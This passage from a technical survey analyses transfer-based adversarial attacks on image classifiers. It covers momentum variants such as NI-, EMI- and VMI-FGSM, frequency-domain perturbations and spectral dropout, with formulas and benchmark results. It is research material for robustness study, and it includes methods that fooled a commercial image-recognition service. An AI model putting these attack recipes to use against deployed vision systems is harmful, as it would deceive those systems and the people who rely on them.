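Later attacks have built on MI-FGSM in two ways. Some change how the attack uses its earlier direction, and others average several gradients from around the current image at each step. Their results bear on two explanations of why momentum improves transfer. The first is that using past direction itself improves transfer. The second is that the gain comes mostly from averaging gradients from nearby points, which momentum does with little extra computation by keeping a running sum over the points the attack has passed through. If the second explanation is right, momentum should add little to an attack that already averages many gradients at every step.

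### Looking ahead and starting early

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, introduced NI-FGSM, which adapts a variant of momentum known as Nesterov's accelerated gradient. The attack jumps ahead along its running sum and computes the gradient there:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + α · μ · gₜ

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(x̃ₜ, y) / ‖∇J(x̃ₜ, y)‖₁

NI-FGSM differs from MI-FGSM only in computing the gradient at a point further ahead rather than at xₜ. Lin and colleagues reason that this corrects the running sum of gradients sooner, which helps the attack escape poor maxima.

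The earlier two-peak example shows this correction. MI-FGSM ran far past the flat peak at x = 6. With μ = 1, NI-FGSM also crosses the sharp peak, but as it nears the flat one, its look-ahead point is already past it, at x = 6.7. The gradients there shrink the running sum, and the attack settles between 5.7 and 6.2.

On real images, the length of the jump depends on how the attack normalises its gradients. A 299 by 299 colour image has 268,203 values, so dividing a gradient by its L1 norm gives its entries an average size of 1/268,203. Even ten gradients in full agreement would then typically move a pixel value by less than a ten-thousandth of one brightness level, and NI-FGSM would behave like MI-FGSM. The two methods' results clearly differ, so working code presumably scales the gradients up, for example by dividing by the average size of their entries instead of the total. The choice doesn't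 affect MI-FGSM, which uses only the sign of the sum.

GI-FGSM, introduced in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), builds up momentum before the attack starts. In the version that Zhang, Yao and Wang tested, the attacker runs five steps of MI-FGSM, discards the perturbation but keeps the running sum of gradients, and restarts from the original image. With μ = 1, the first real step then follows the sum of six gradients instead of a single gradient. In their February 2026 benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues describe the preliminary steps as larger than usual, which helps the attack escape local maxima.

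### Sampling several points

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, changed the look-ahead direction from the running sum to the previous step's gradient, while still computing one gradient per step. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the mean success rate on three other undefended networks was 40.9% for MI-FGSM, 47.8% for NI-FGSM and 56.1% for their method.

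They then sampled N points along the same line, which gave EMI-FGSM:

ḡₜ = (1/N) · Σ ∇J(xₜ + cᵢ · ḡₜ₋₁, y)

The average ḡₜ replaces the current gradient in MI-FGSM's running sum. With 11 coefficients cᵢ evenly spaced from −7 to 7, the mean success rate rose to 67.4%.

Five of these points lie ahead of the current image, five lie behind it and one is the image itself. If the gradient changes at a steady rate along the line, the differences ahead and behind cancel out, and the average equals the gradient at the current image. EMI-FGSM can therefore gain only by smoothing out irregular changes in the gradient, which is closer to averaging than to looking ahead.

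VMI-FGSM, which Wang and He (2021) introduced in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, samples in all directions. At each step, it computes gradients at 20 random points, up to 24 away from the current image in each pixel value. It subtracts the image's own gradient from their average and uses the difference, v, to correct the gradient at the next step:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (∇J(xₜ, y) + vₜ) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y) + vₜ‖₁

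vₜ₊₁ = (1/N) · Σ ∇J(xₜ + rᵢ, y) − ∇J(xₜ, y)

Here rᵢ is the random shift to point i. Suppose one pixel's gradient was 0.5 at the previous image and averaged 0.2 in the neighbourhood, so v is −0.3. If its gradient is now 0.4, the corrected value is 0.1, which is the old neighbourhood average plus the change in the gradient since then, 0.2 + (0.4 − 0.5). VMI-FGSM therefore comes close to averaging gradients over the neighbourhood, and would do exactly that if v came from the current neighbourhood instead of the previous one.

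### Scores and costs

The table gives results from the February 2026 benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The number of gradients is based on ten steps and each attack's usual settings.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Mean success on seven undefended targets | Benchmark's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 34.3% | 38.3% |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 37.6% | 40.0% |
| GI-FGSM | 15 | 44.2% | 44.7% |
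| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 54.6% | 52.7% |
| EMI-FGSM | 110 | 58.3% | 54.7% |

The benchmark's own averages cover 13 models, including the surrogate and five defences. All five attacks fool the surrogate at least 99.6% of the time, so including it makes the differences in transfer look smaller. VMI-FGSM leads MI-FGSM by 20.3 percentage points on the undefended targets but by only 14.4 in the benchmark's average.

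NI-FGSM improves on MI-FGSM without computing any extra gradients, and GI-FGSM needs only five extra for its gain. VMI-FGSM computes 21 times as many gradients as MI-FGSM. Comparing the attacks at ten steps each is reasonable for an attacker with plenty of computing time, but it is an unfair test of momentum because the attacks with the highest scores also compute far more gradients.

The ranking does not depend only on how many gradients an attack computes, since EMI-FGSM beat VMI-FGSM with about half as many. Its lead came entirely from the three convolutional targets, where it averaged 76.9% to VMI-FGSM's 65.0%. On the four vision transformers, VMI-FGSM was slightly ahead, with 46.7% to 44.4%. VMI-FGSM also led in Zhang, Yao and Wang's tests with VGG-16 as the surrogate, with 69.5% to 65.0%.

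Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several later attacks do not beat VMI-FGSM, and they blame unfair comparisons in earlier papers. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VMI-FGSM in their table, ten have a lower average. Their criticism is fair for papers that claimed progress without testing against VMI-FGSM.

The benchmark's comparison has a similar problem. The two attacks it singles out, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, compute only one gradient per step, like MI-FGSM, so MI-FGSM is a better baseline for them. On the seven undefended targets, AdaMSI-FGM averaged 37.7%, above MI-FGSM and level with NI-FGSM, while AI-FGTM averaged 31.5%, below MI-FGSM.

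### Separating direction from averaging

Wang and He also added their correction to NI-FGSM, so their results separate the effect of looking ahead from that of sampling neighbours. The table averages success rates over 12 pairs of undefended surrogates and targets.

| | Gradient at the current image | Gradient at the look-ahead point |
|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 48.7% (MI-FGSM) | 54.0% (NI-FGSM) |
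| 20 neighbours | 70.3% (VMI-FGSM) | 74.9% |

Looking ahead added about 5 points and sampling neighbours about 21, and each gain was nearly the same with or without the other. Averaging over neighbours helped more, although it requires 20 extra gradients per step and looking ahead requires none. All four attacks use momentum, so the table measures the benefit of computing the gradient in a better place, but not the benefit of the running sum itself.

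The one-gradient attack by Wang, Lin and colleagues is better evidence that past direction helps. It gained 15.2 points over MI-FGSM without computing any additional gradients, more than half of EMI-FGSM's total gain of 26.4. But it looked ahead along only the most recent gradient and still beat NI-FGSM, which uses the whole running sum. The researchers conclude that the running sum holds too much old information to guide the look-ahead well, which would mean that recent direction matters more than direction accumulated over many steps.

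They also tested whether EMI-FGSM's points need to lie along a past direction by using random points near the image instead. These worked considerably worse on undefended models, but they were at most 1.6 away from the current image in each pixel value, while VMI-FGSM samples up to 24 away. Wang and He found that transfer to undefended models improved as they widened VMI-FGSM's neighbourhood up to 24. The random points may therefore have done worse because they were too close to the image, rather than because they ignored the past direction.

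Measuring how much momentum's running sum contributes requires an attack that averages gradients without momentum. The spatial momentum study by Wang, Yan and Wei included one, which averaged gradients over twelve padded copies of the image. On Inception-ResNet-v2, momentum added 26.0 points without the copies and 22.3 with them. This counts against the view that momentum helps by averaging gradients, which predicts a much larger drop.

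### Steps, schedules and second copies

Zhang, Yao and Wang tested several tricks that change where an attack computes its gradients or how much weight each gradient gets. One trick, a scheduled step size, makes early steps longer and later ones shorter. With the exponential schedule, the first of ten steps uses 63% of the total movement, about 10 of the 16 brightness levels allowed. This schedule raised MI-FGSM's average success rate from 55.6% to 59.9% without computing more gradients. The best schedule differed between attacks, and some schedules made an attack worse. For VMI-FGSM, the best was a gentler logarithmic schedule, which raised the rate from 69.5% to 73.9%.

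VMI-FGSM also kept improving with more steps, up to the tested maximum of 20. Tuning five attacks for Google's image-recognition service raised their average success on 100 images from 23.6% to 35.2%. The tuned settings required two gradient computations per image for I-FGSM, five for MI-FGSM and 512 for VMI-FGSM.

In one of their comparisons, which used nearly equal computation, MI-FGSM reached at most 56.7% with up to 20 steps, while GI-FGSM reached 60.7% with 15 gradients. Using five gradients to build up momentum was therefore more effective than using them for extra steps, which supports the past-direction position.

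But building up momentum did not always help. It lowered NI-FGSM's rate slightly on VGG-16, from 57.4% to 56.9%, and VMI-FGSM's rate on DenseNet-121 from 88.5% to 85.5%. Starting from random points around the image instead raised these rates to 64.8% and 91.7%. That fits the averaging position, although the random version may have needed more computation, because its published algorithm runs several steps from each of the five points, which could mean 25 preliminary gradients instead of five.

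Their "dual example" trick gives the clearest support for averaging. The attacker runs a second copy of the image alongside the attack, starting from random noise and moving by I-FGSM. The attack then uses the gradients from this copy instead of its own. One copy adds no gradients, but using several copies and averaging their gradients does. The paper gives the number of copies as three in one place and five in another. These are the average success rates with equal step sizes:

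| Source of gradients | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Gain from momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack's own path | 36.1% | 55.6% | 19.5 points |
| One second copy | 48.9% | 56.1% | 7.2 points |
| Several second copies | 62.3% | 65.5% | 3.2 points |

Here, momentum's contribution shrinks, as the averaging view predicts, and I-FGSM with several copies even beats ordinary MI-FGSM. The study with padded copies found nearly the opposite, but we can't tell why because the two studies used different surrogates, targets and kinds of copies. The padded copies were altered versions of the image, also resized, while in the other study each copy follows its own path.

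### A case for purer Nesterov momentum

Lin and Long (2025), in *The strength of Nesterov's accelerated gradient in boosting transferability*, argue that NI-FGSM has not shown what Nesterov momentum can do. In their view, its normalisation and sign step distort the gradient so much that it no longer follows Nesterov's method. Their attack, Diff-AdaNAG, keeps two images. One, z, follows the gradients, and the other, x, moves part of the way towards z at each step:

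ωₜ = (1 − θₜ) · xₜ + θₜ · zₜ

zₜ₊₁ = Clip( zₜ + (ηₜ/θₜ) · ∇J(ωₜ, y) / vₜ )

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − θₜ) · xₜ + θₜ · zₜ₊₁

The weight θₜ starts at 1, ηₜ is 0.05/(t + 2), and vₜ is each pixel's running sum of squared gradients. The attack also removes noise from ωₜ with a diffusion model before computing the gradient. This step is meant to keep the perturbation hard to see.

Lin and Long tested the attack on 500 ImageNet photographs with a small budget of 4/255 and 20 steps. These are the mean success rates on eleven other convolutional networks, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate:

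| Attack | Diffusion model | Mean success |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | No | 42.2% |
| NI-FGSM | No | 57.8% |
| Diff-PGD | Yes | 55.3% |
| Diff-AdaNAG | Yes | 62.3% |

Diff-AdaNAG beat NI-FGSM by 4.5 points, and its changes were less visible by two standard measures. But adding the diffusion model to PGD raised success by 13.1 points, and then replacing PGD's steps with the new ones added another 7.0. The study did not test the new steps without diffusion, or NI-FGSM with it, so it cannot show that purer Nesterov momentum is better than NI-FGSM's version.

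The attack's first step is also still close to a sign step, almost the same as FGSM with the full budget. By the published formula, a pixel's first move is 0.025 divided by the size of its gradient, on a scale of 0 to 1, while the budget on that scale is only 0.016. Clipping stops the move at that limit unless the gradient exceeds about 1.6, which would be huge for a single pixel value.

Other results in the paper are weaker than its conclusions. PGD's success rate on one target, ShuffleNet, was between 46.6% and 50.4% from all eleven surrogates, which suggests that ShuffleNet's errors on clean images account for much of that rate. In a comparison with attacks on a network's internal features, Lin and Long report that their attack, Diff-AdaNAG, had the highest average transfer rate, 45.0% against 42.8% for CAAM. But the rates in their table average 49.7% for Diff-AdaNAG and 51.1% for CAAM.

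### The share due to inertia

Momentum clearly improves transfer when an attack computes one gradient per step, but its share of the gain in later attacks depends heavily on the settings. In Zhang, Yao and Wang's tests at default settings, the success rate was 33.4 points higher for VMI-FGSM than for I-FGSM, and adding momentum to I-FGSM, which gives MI-FGSM, accounted for 58% of that gain. With the best settings for each attack, the total gain was 22.2 points and momentum's share was 23%. Both shares include any gain that momentum and averaging could each produce on their own, because momentum was added first.

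Averaging nearby gradients probably accounts for most of the further improvement beyond MI-FGSM. It is less certain whether averaging could replace momentum, because the second copies suggest that it nearly can, but the padded copies suggest otherwise.

An experiment with equal computation could show whether momentum improves transfer by carrying over past direction or by averaging gradients. Each attack would use 210 gradients per image, divided into 10 steps with 21 points each, 42 steps with 5 points, or 210 steps with 1 point. Researchers would run each division with μ = 0 and with μ = 1, tuning the step size separately for each. They would sample the points both at random and along the previous gradient, at matched distances, and record the average pixel change, since momentum makes perturbations larger. If the gain comes from past direction, the attacks with momentum should keep a clear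 lead even with 21 points per step. If it comes mostly from averaging, that lead should nearly disappear as the number of points per step rises.

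## Which image frequencies carry transferable perturbations

Momentum and averaging change how an attack combines its gradients, while other attacks change the image's frequencies before computing each gradient. Researchers disagree about which frequencies matter for transfer. Some argue that perturbations transfer best when they are low-frequency, meaning that they vary smoothly across the image. Others argue that models also rely on fine, high-frequency detail, and that the most useful frequencies depend on the data and on how the target model was trained.

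### From pixels to frequencies

Frequency in an image describes how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel. A clear sky consists mostly of low frequencies, while fur, sharp edges and noise contain high ones. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a row of N pixel values as a sum of N cosine waves, starting with a constant. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, give the coefficient of wave k as

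g[k] = λₖ · Σ xₙ · cos( (2n + 1)kπ / 2N )

where n runs from 0 to N − 1, λ₀ is √(1/N), and every other λₖ is √(2/N). For two pixels with values 10 and 6, this gives

g[0] = 0.707 × (10 + 6) = 11.31

g[1] = 0.707 × (10 − 6) = 2.83

The first coefficient is proportional to the average of the two pixels, and the second to their difference. Multiplying each coefficient by its wave and adding the results reverses the transform. The first pixel is 0.707 × 11.31 + 0.707 × 2.83 = 8 + 2 = 10, and the second is 8 − 2 = 6. The transform also preserves L2 length. In this example, the squares of the pixels and the squares of the coefficients both add up to 136.

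A perturbation's coefficients add to those of the image. Raising both pixels by 1 changes the first coefficient to 12.73 and leaves the second unchanged. Raising one pixel by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the first coefficient unchanged and changes the second to 4.24. Both perturbations use the same budget per pixel, but one is purely low-frequency and the other purely high-frequency.

For a whole image, the transform runs along the rows and then the columns of each colour channel. An attacker can confine a perturbation to one frequency band by setting the coefficients outside that band to zero, which is called masking, and then inverting the transform.

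### The case for low frequencies

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2019), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, restricted perturbations to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, or 2,352 of 150,528 coefficients. A white-box attack on a ResNet-50 still succeeded on every image, although the average squared pixel change was about 2.5 times as large. With only 147 coefficients, success fell to 56.0%. They mainly wanted to reduce the number of queries in trial-and-error attacks, not to study transfer. Their results don't show whether low frequencies are special or whether searching fewer dimensions is simply easier.

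In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), Sharma, Ding and Brubaker designed an experiment to separate these two possibilities. They ran MI-FGSM on 1,000 images from the 2017 competition and masked the perturbation during and after the attack. One mask kept low frequencies, one kept middle frequencies, one kept high frequencies, and a fourth kept randomly chosen rows and columns of coefficients. All four kept the same number of coefficients, for example 18.3% of the total. The random mask was the control because it shrinks the search as much as the low-frequency mask does but, on average, discards most of the low frequencies. If a smaller search were enough, both masks should help.

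Only the low-frequency mask helped. It consistently beat the other three masks, and it also beat the attack with no mask when the target was a defended model. Across 20 pairs of surrogates and defended targets, it clearly improved untargeted but not targeted transfer. The defended models all included adversarial training, and low-frequency perturbations fooled them about as often as they fooled undefended models.

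However, the low-frequency mask did not improve transfer between undefended models. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these models share weaknesses at other frequencies too, whereas adversarial training removes weaknesses mainly outside the low band. They could not tell whether low-frequency robustness is inherently hard to learn or the training rarely included such perturbations. The low-frequency perturbations were also visible at the usual budget of 16/255, a drawback that the budget does not measure.

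Some recent attacks still build on the low-frequency view. *IDATA* (2026) perturbs only the low-frequency part of a diffusion model's internal representation, on the grounds that high-frequency detail is specific to the surrogate. *Season* (2026) instead isolates the high-frequency part of the gradient and uses it to attack background textures.

### Models also rely on fine detail

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs with the low frequencies removed. The classifier correctly labelled more than 50% of similarly filtered test images, using detail that people can barely see. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' claim that models learn useful patterns that people do not notice.

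Yin and colleagues examined which frequencies could mislead a model by adding one wave at a time to test images and recording the error rate. They used the Fourier transform, a relative of the DCT. Ordinary networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. PGD's perturbations for an ordinary network were spread evenly across the spectrum, so they look high-frequency next to photographs, which are mostly low-frequency.

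Adversarial training made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the very lowest. When Yin and colleagues added random noise only at the lowest frequencies of CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained network's error rate was more than twice the ordinary network's. This helps explain why low-frequency attacks worked so well on Sharma and colleagues' defended models.

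Maiya and colleagues argue that the most vulnerable frequencies depend on the dataset. They confined PGD to one frequency at a time and measured the damage. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against ordinary networks, and low-frequency attacks worked best against adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, ordinary networks were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training made them more robust across the spectrum without changing the overall pattern.

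The datasets also differed in how much networks needed low frequencies to learn. When Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images missing a random 90% of the coefficients in the lowest quarter of the spectrum, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet.

These results can be true alongside Yin and colleagues' finding that ordinary ImageNet networks are sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, though the two seem to conflict. Yin and colleagues' ImageNet plot covers only the 63 by 63 frequencies around the lowest one, which is roughly the lower 28% of the range in each direction for a photograph 224 pixels wide.

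Sharma and colleagues found no benefit from low-frequency masking on CIFAR-10 and suggested that its 32-pixel-wide images are too small to have a varied spectrum. Maiya and colleagues saw similar gradient patterns after shrinking ImageNet photographs, which suggests that content matters as well as size. Later work partly supports the difference between datasets. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found CIFAR-10 networks vulnerable to both low and high frequencies, and Tiny ImageNet networks mainly to low ones.

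### High frequencies within low bands

In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) divided the spectrum more finely using wavelets, short waves that can also be used to locate a pattern in the image. They split each image into a low and a high band, split both bands again, and then split the resulting bands once more. In each band, they measured the cosine similarity between the original image and the adversarial version made with FGSM or PGD.

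After the first split, the similarity averaged 0.9989 in the low band and 0.7826 in the high band across three datasets and four networks. After the third split, it was lowest in two bands, at 0.6473 and 0.6915. The researchers describe these bands as the high-frequency parts of lower bands and conclude that perturbations are concentrated there, but their closing section refers instead to the lower-frequency parts of high bands.

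Cosine similarity measures how large a change is relative to the image's own content, not in absolute terms. Suppose an image has length 100 in one band and 1 in another, and an attack adds a perpendicular change of length 1 to each. The similarity is 0.99995 in the first band and 0.71 in the second. Because photographs have most of their content in the lowest band, a large perturbation there could easily leave the similarity close to 1.

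The bands where ordinary perturbations cause the largest relative change are not necessarily the best ones to attack. The study's own attack can perturb any chosen band. In a test with three bands, perturbing only the lowest-frequency band succeeded 95.5% of the time, compared with 63.7% and 82.2% for the two bands with the lowest similarity. Perturbing all three raised success to 99.5%. The attack queries the target model, so these results do not measure transfer.

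### The best band depends on the target

Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, trained some networks on ordinary images and others on images with only low or only high frequencies, then tested how well adversarial examples transferred between them. Examples made on an ordinary network transferred well to the high-frequency networks, lowering their accuracy to about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on a small version of ImageNet. Transfer from the high-frequency networks to ordinary ones weakened as the filter removed more low frequencies from the training images. Transfer between ordinary and low-frequency networks also weakened in both directions as the filter removed more high frequencies.

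Bernhard and colleagues conclude that a perturbation needs a wide range of frequencies to work well. Their experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the perturbation's frequency band, because training a surrogate on heavily filtered images also makes it less similar to the target model. The result still agrees with Sharma and colleagues' finding that a low-frequency mask does not improve transfer between undefended models.

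In *Exploring Frequencies via Feature Mixing and Meta-Learning for Improving Adversarial Transferability*, Weng, Luo and Li (2024) found that the better choice of band depends on the target. At each step, their attack gives the surrogate either the whole adversarial image or only its low-frequency part, and mixes in features of the original image at a randomly chosen layer. Each step first produces a series of trial images, then averages the gradients over them. The table gives mean success rates with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

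| First stage | Second stage | Three undefended targets | Four adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Whole image | 90.9% | 61.0% |
| Low frequencies | Low frequencies | 85.9% | 78.7% |
| Whole image | Low frequencies | 91.5% | 62.4% |
| Low frequencies | Whole image | 89.0% | 79.6% |

Using only low frequencies throughout lowers the attack's success rate by 5 percentage points on undefended targets and raises it by nearly 18 on adversarially trained ones. Starting with low frequencies and finishing with the whole image keeps the gain and recovers most of the loss. The reverse order barely raises the success rate on defended targets, so success also depends on when the attack uses each band.

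A two-pixel example shows how the best frequency band can change. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is (3, −1) and an adversarially trained target's gradient is (3, 1).

| Perturbation | Rise in surrogate's loss | Rise in target's loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), low frequency | 2 | 4 |
| (1, −1), high frequency | 4 | 2 |

FGSM uses the signs of the surrogate's gradient, which gives the perturbation (1, −1). Restricting the attack to low frequencies weakens it on the surrogate but doubles its effect on the target. If the target were undefended and had the same gradient as the surrogate, the restriction would only weaken the attack.

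### Three bands that are easy to confuse

Much of the dispute comes from conflating three measurements: the frequency band a perturbation occupies, the band a model is sensitive to, and the band an attack alters in the input while computing the gradient.

Researchers find which frequencies a perturbation occupies by computing the spectrum of the difference between the adversarial and original images. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) did this and found that its perturbations were concentrated near the lowest frequency, while those of GI-FGSM were spread more widely. The paper links this concentration to the attack's strong transfer, but the attack builds its images with a decoder that favours smooth changes, so the concentration may be a product of the decoder rather than the cause of the transfer.

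A model's sensitivity to different frequencies does not depend on the attack used. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) measures this sensitivity with the Fourier transform of the input gradient and finds that it depends on the dataset, training method and architecture. A perturbation can miss frequency bands to which a model is sensitive. In the two-pixel example, the low-frequency coefficient accounts for 20% of the squared length of the surrogate's gradient, but FGSM's perturbation has no low-frequency component.

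Maiya and colleagues note that the sign step can also add frequencies that the gradient lacks. Over four pixels, the lowest-frequency wave that is not constant is (0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92). Taking signs turns it into (1, 1, −1, −1), which has about 15% of its squared length at the highest frequency. Filtering only the gradient therefore does not keep the perturbation strictly within the chosen band.

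If an attack completely removes a frequency band from the input during the gradient computation, the gradient contains nothing in that band either. For example, if two pixels have values of 10 and 6, removing the high frequency means the surrogate model receives 8 for both. Its loss then depends only on their average, so both pixels receive the same gradient. This probably explains why Weng and colleagues' attack changed the low-frequency part of images by 570 on their measure, compared with 311 to 320 for five other attacks with nearly the same total distortion.

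If the attack instead multiplies a coefficient by a random factor, it scales the gradient in that band by the same factor but does not remove it. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) argues for disturbing high-frequency content in the input because this could help identify the features most worth attacking. This argument is about finding a good gradient, and the resulting perturbation need not be high-frequency. Attacks that randomise the whole spectrum also let the perturbation use any band, so their success does not show which frequencies make the perturbation transfer.

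## Spectral dropout and random spectral scaling

Several attacks randomly alter an image's frequencies before computing each gradient. Spectral dropout sets some of the frequency coefficients to zero, while spectral scaling multiplies each coefficient by a random factor near one. These attacks usually alter several copies of the image and average their gradients. This could improve transfer because the altered copies act like a varied set of surrogates, because averaging more gradients helps in itself, or because the changes filter out frequencies that matter only to the surrogate.

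### A term from training

Spectral dropout began as a way to train networks. Ordinary dropout switches off random units during training so that the other units cannot depend on them. Khan, Hayat and Porikli (2017), in *Regularization of Deep Neural Networks with Spectral Dropout*, applied the idea to frequencies. They took the discrete cosine transform (DCT) of a layer's activations, removed coefficients below a threshold, which they regarded as noise, and kept each stronger coefficient with probability p before reversing the transform. Networks trained this way made fewer errors on new images and learned about twice as fast as with ordinary dropout.

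When spectral dropout is used in an attack, it removes frequency coefficients of the input image instead of a layer's activations, and it chooses them at random regardless of size. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework*, had already tried a simpler version that sets random pixels to zero before computing each gradient. They found that dropout rates of up to 50% barely changed the loss and accuracy of seven networks on 1,000 clean images. In their view, dropout acts as a weak defence by removing part of the perturbation, so the attack has to find a perturbation that still works when part of it is missing. The same reasoning applies to dropping frequency coefficients.

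### One step of the attack

Each step of an attack with spectral dropout works as follows:

1. Compute the DCT of each colour channel of the current image xₜ.
2. Set each coefficient in the chosen band to zero with probability p.
3. Reverse the transform to get an altered copy of the image.
4. Give the copy to the surrogate, and compute how the loss changes with the pixels of xₜ.
5. Repeat with new random choices, and average the N gradients.
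6. Move xₜ along the sign of the average, and clip it to the budget.

Spectral scaling differs only in the second step. The attack discards the copies afterwards, so the finished adversarial example keeps all its frequencies. With D for the DCT, mᵢ for the random factors of copy i, and ⊙ for multiplying matching entries, the averaged gradient is

ḡₜ = (1/N) · Σ ∇J( D⁻¹(mᵢ ⊙ D(xₜ)), y )

To use momentum, between the last two steps the attack adds this average to MI-FGSM's running sum, then follows the sign of the sum instead.

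### How the mask filters the gradient

As noted earlier, removing or scaling a frequency band in the image does the same to that band of the gradient. The chain rule shows this for any set of random factors, or mask. If h is the surrogate's gradient at the altered copy, the gradient for the original pixels is

D⁻¹( m ⊙ D(h) )

which applies the same mask to the gradient.

Suppose the mask changes only the second coefficient of the earlier two-pixel image (10, 6), which reflects the difference between the pixels. Suppose also that the surrogate's gradient is (3, −1) on every copy.

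| Factor for the difference coefficient | Image the surrogate receives | Gradient for the original pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | (10, 6) | (3, −1) |
| 0 (dropout) | (8, 8) | (1, 1) |
| 1.5 | (11, 5) | (4, −2) |
| 0.5 | (9, 7) | (2, 0) |

The gradients for factors of 1.5 and 0.5 average to (3, −1), the original gradient. If the surrogate's gradient is the same on every copy, averaging over many copies multiplies each of its coefficients by the average factor. Scaling with an average factor of one therefore leaves the gradient unchanged, while dropout multiplies each affected coefficient by 1 − p. If the attack drops the difference coefficient in 10% of copies, the average gradient is (2.8, −0.8).

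If the attack drops every coefficient with the same probability, the whole gradient shrinks by the same proportion on average, which doesn't affect the sign step. Dropout therefore filters the average gradient only if it affects some frequency bands more than others.

In practice, the surrogate's gradient differs between copies. For independent factors with an average of one and variance v, the next term in the approximation adds

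v · Hₖₖ · cₖ

to coefficient k of the average gradient. Here cₖ is the image's own coefficient and Hₖₖ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to it. For factors spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, v is about 0.083. Any benefit of mean-one scaling that survives averaging over many copies must come from this kind of curvature, since the simple filtering effect has averaged out.

### Dropout in the highest frequencies

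Zhang, Yao and Wang described three changes, including spectral dropout, that affect only the top 20% of frequencies. Dropout sets a random 10% of the values in that band to zero, or about 2% of all coefficients. Scaling multiplies values by a random factor between 0 and 1, and the third change adds uniform random noise.

These changes were added to spectrum simulation, an existing attack that randomly scales the whole spectrum. Restricting that attack to the top 20% of frequencies raised its average success rate by 1.84 percentage points. The version with dropout, scaling and noise beat the original attack by 5.36 points, but this combined gain does not show whether dropout helped more than scaling or noise.

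The mask calculation suggests that scaling is a stronger filter than dropout or added noise. Scaling halves the top band of the gradient on average if all factors between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Dropout damps that band by only 10% on average, and added noise does not damp it at all.

When Zhang, Yao and Wang applied the changes to all frequencies instead of the top 20%, success fell by 3.72 points. They take this as evidence that high frequencies are especially useful for transfer. But dropping or shrinking high frequencies in the image also reduces them in the gradient, so the attack may work better because its perturbation contains less fine detail. Success may also have fallen because a photograph's largest coefficients are at low frequencies, and dropping those damages the image much more than dropping high ones.

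The gain was smaller when the attack already used many other improvements. In a combined attack on five defences, removing the high-frequency changes lowered the success rate by an average of 0.7 points.

### The spectrum simulation attack

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, introduced spectrum simulation, which later papers call SSA or SSM. It alters each copy of the image by

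T(x) = D⁻¹( D(x + ξ) ⊙ m )

where ξ is Gaussian noise and each entry of m is a random factor between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ. Long and colleagues set ρ to 0.5 and the noise's standard deviation to the perturbation budget of 16. They used 20 copies in each of ten steps, or 200 gradients per image.

Only the mask depends on working in the frequency domain. The DCT turns Gaussian noise into Gaussian noise of the same strength, so adding it to the coefficients is the same as adding it to the pixels. The mask multiplies each coefficient by a random factor, which changes the largest coefficients most. These are usually the low-frequency ones, so the changes to the image are mostly smooth. For example, the constant coefficient of a colour channel sets its average brightness, so the mask can halve that brightness or raise it by half.

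Long and colleagues also found that spectrum simulation worked best with a single transform of the whole image, whereas earlier frequency attacks often split the image into small blocks and transformed each separately. Small blocks may work less well because neighbouring blocks can differ sharply in brightness when each 8 by 8 block has its own mask, which turns the image into a patchwork.

Long and colleagues tested the attack with Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152 as surrogates. For each surrogate, the table gives the average success rate on the five other undefended networks. Their own averages are higher because they include the surrogate.

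| Attack | Gradients per step | Mean success on other networks |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 52.1% |
| Spectrum simulation without momentum | 20 | 62.8% |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 71.9% |
| Spectrum simulation with momentum | 20 | 86.7% |

Momentum added 23.9 points even though the attack already averaged 20 gradients per step. This agrees with the earlier experiment on padded copies and counts against the idea that averaging can replace momentum.

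### Do the copies imitate other models?

Long and colleagues argue that models rely on similar parts of an image but on different frequencies. To show this, they use the spectrum saliency map, which measures how fast the loss changes with each DCT coefficient of the image and equals the DCT of the input gradient. The maps, averaged over all images, differed clearly between three ordinary networks and a defended one.

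Long and colleagues then made five altered copies of each image and averaged the surrogate's maps for them. The averaged map covered almost all the frequencies that stood out in the other models' maps. Maps from copies made by scaling pixel values or mixing in other images covered fewer. They conclude that each altered copy makes the surrogate behave like a different model, so the attack resembles an ensemble attack.

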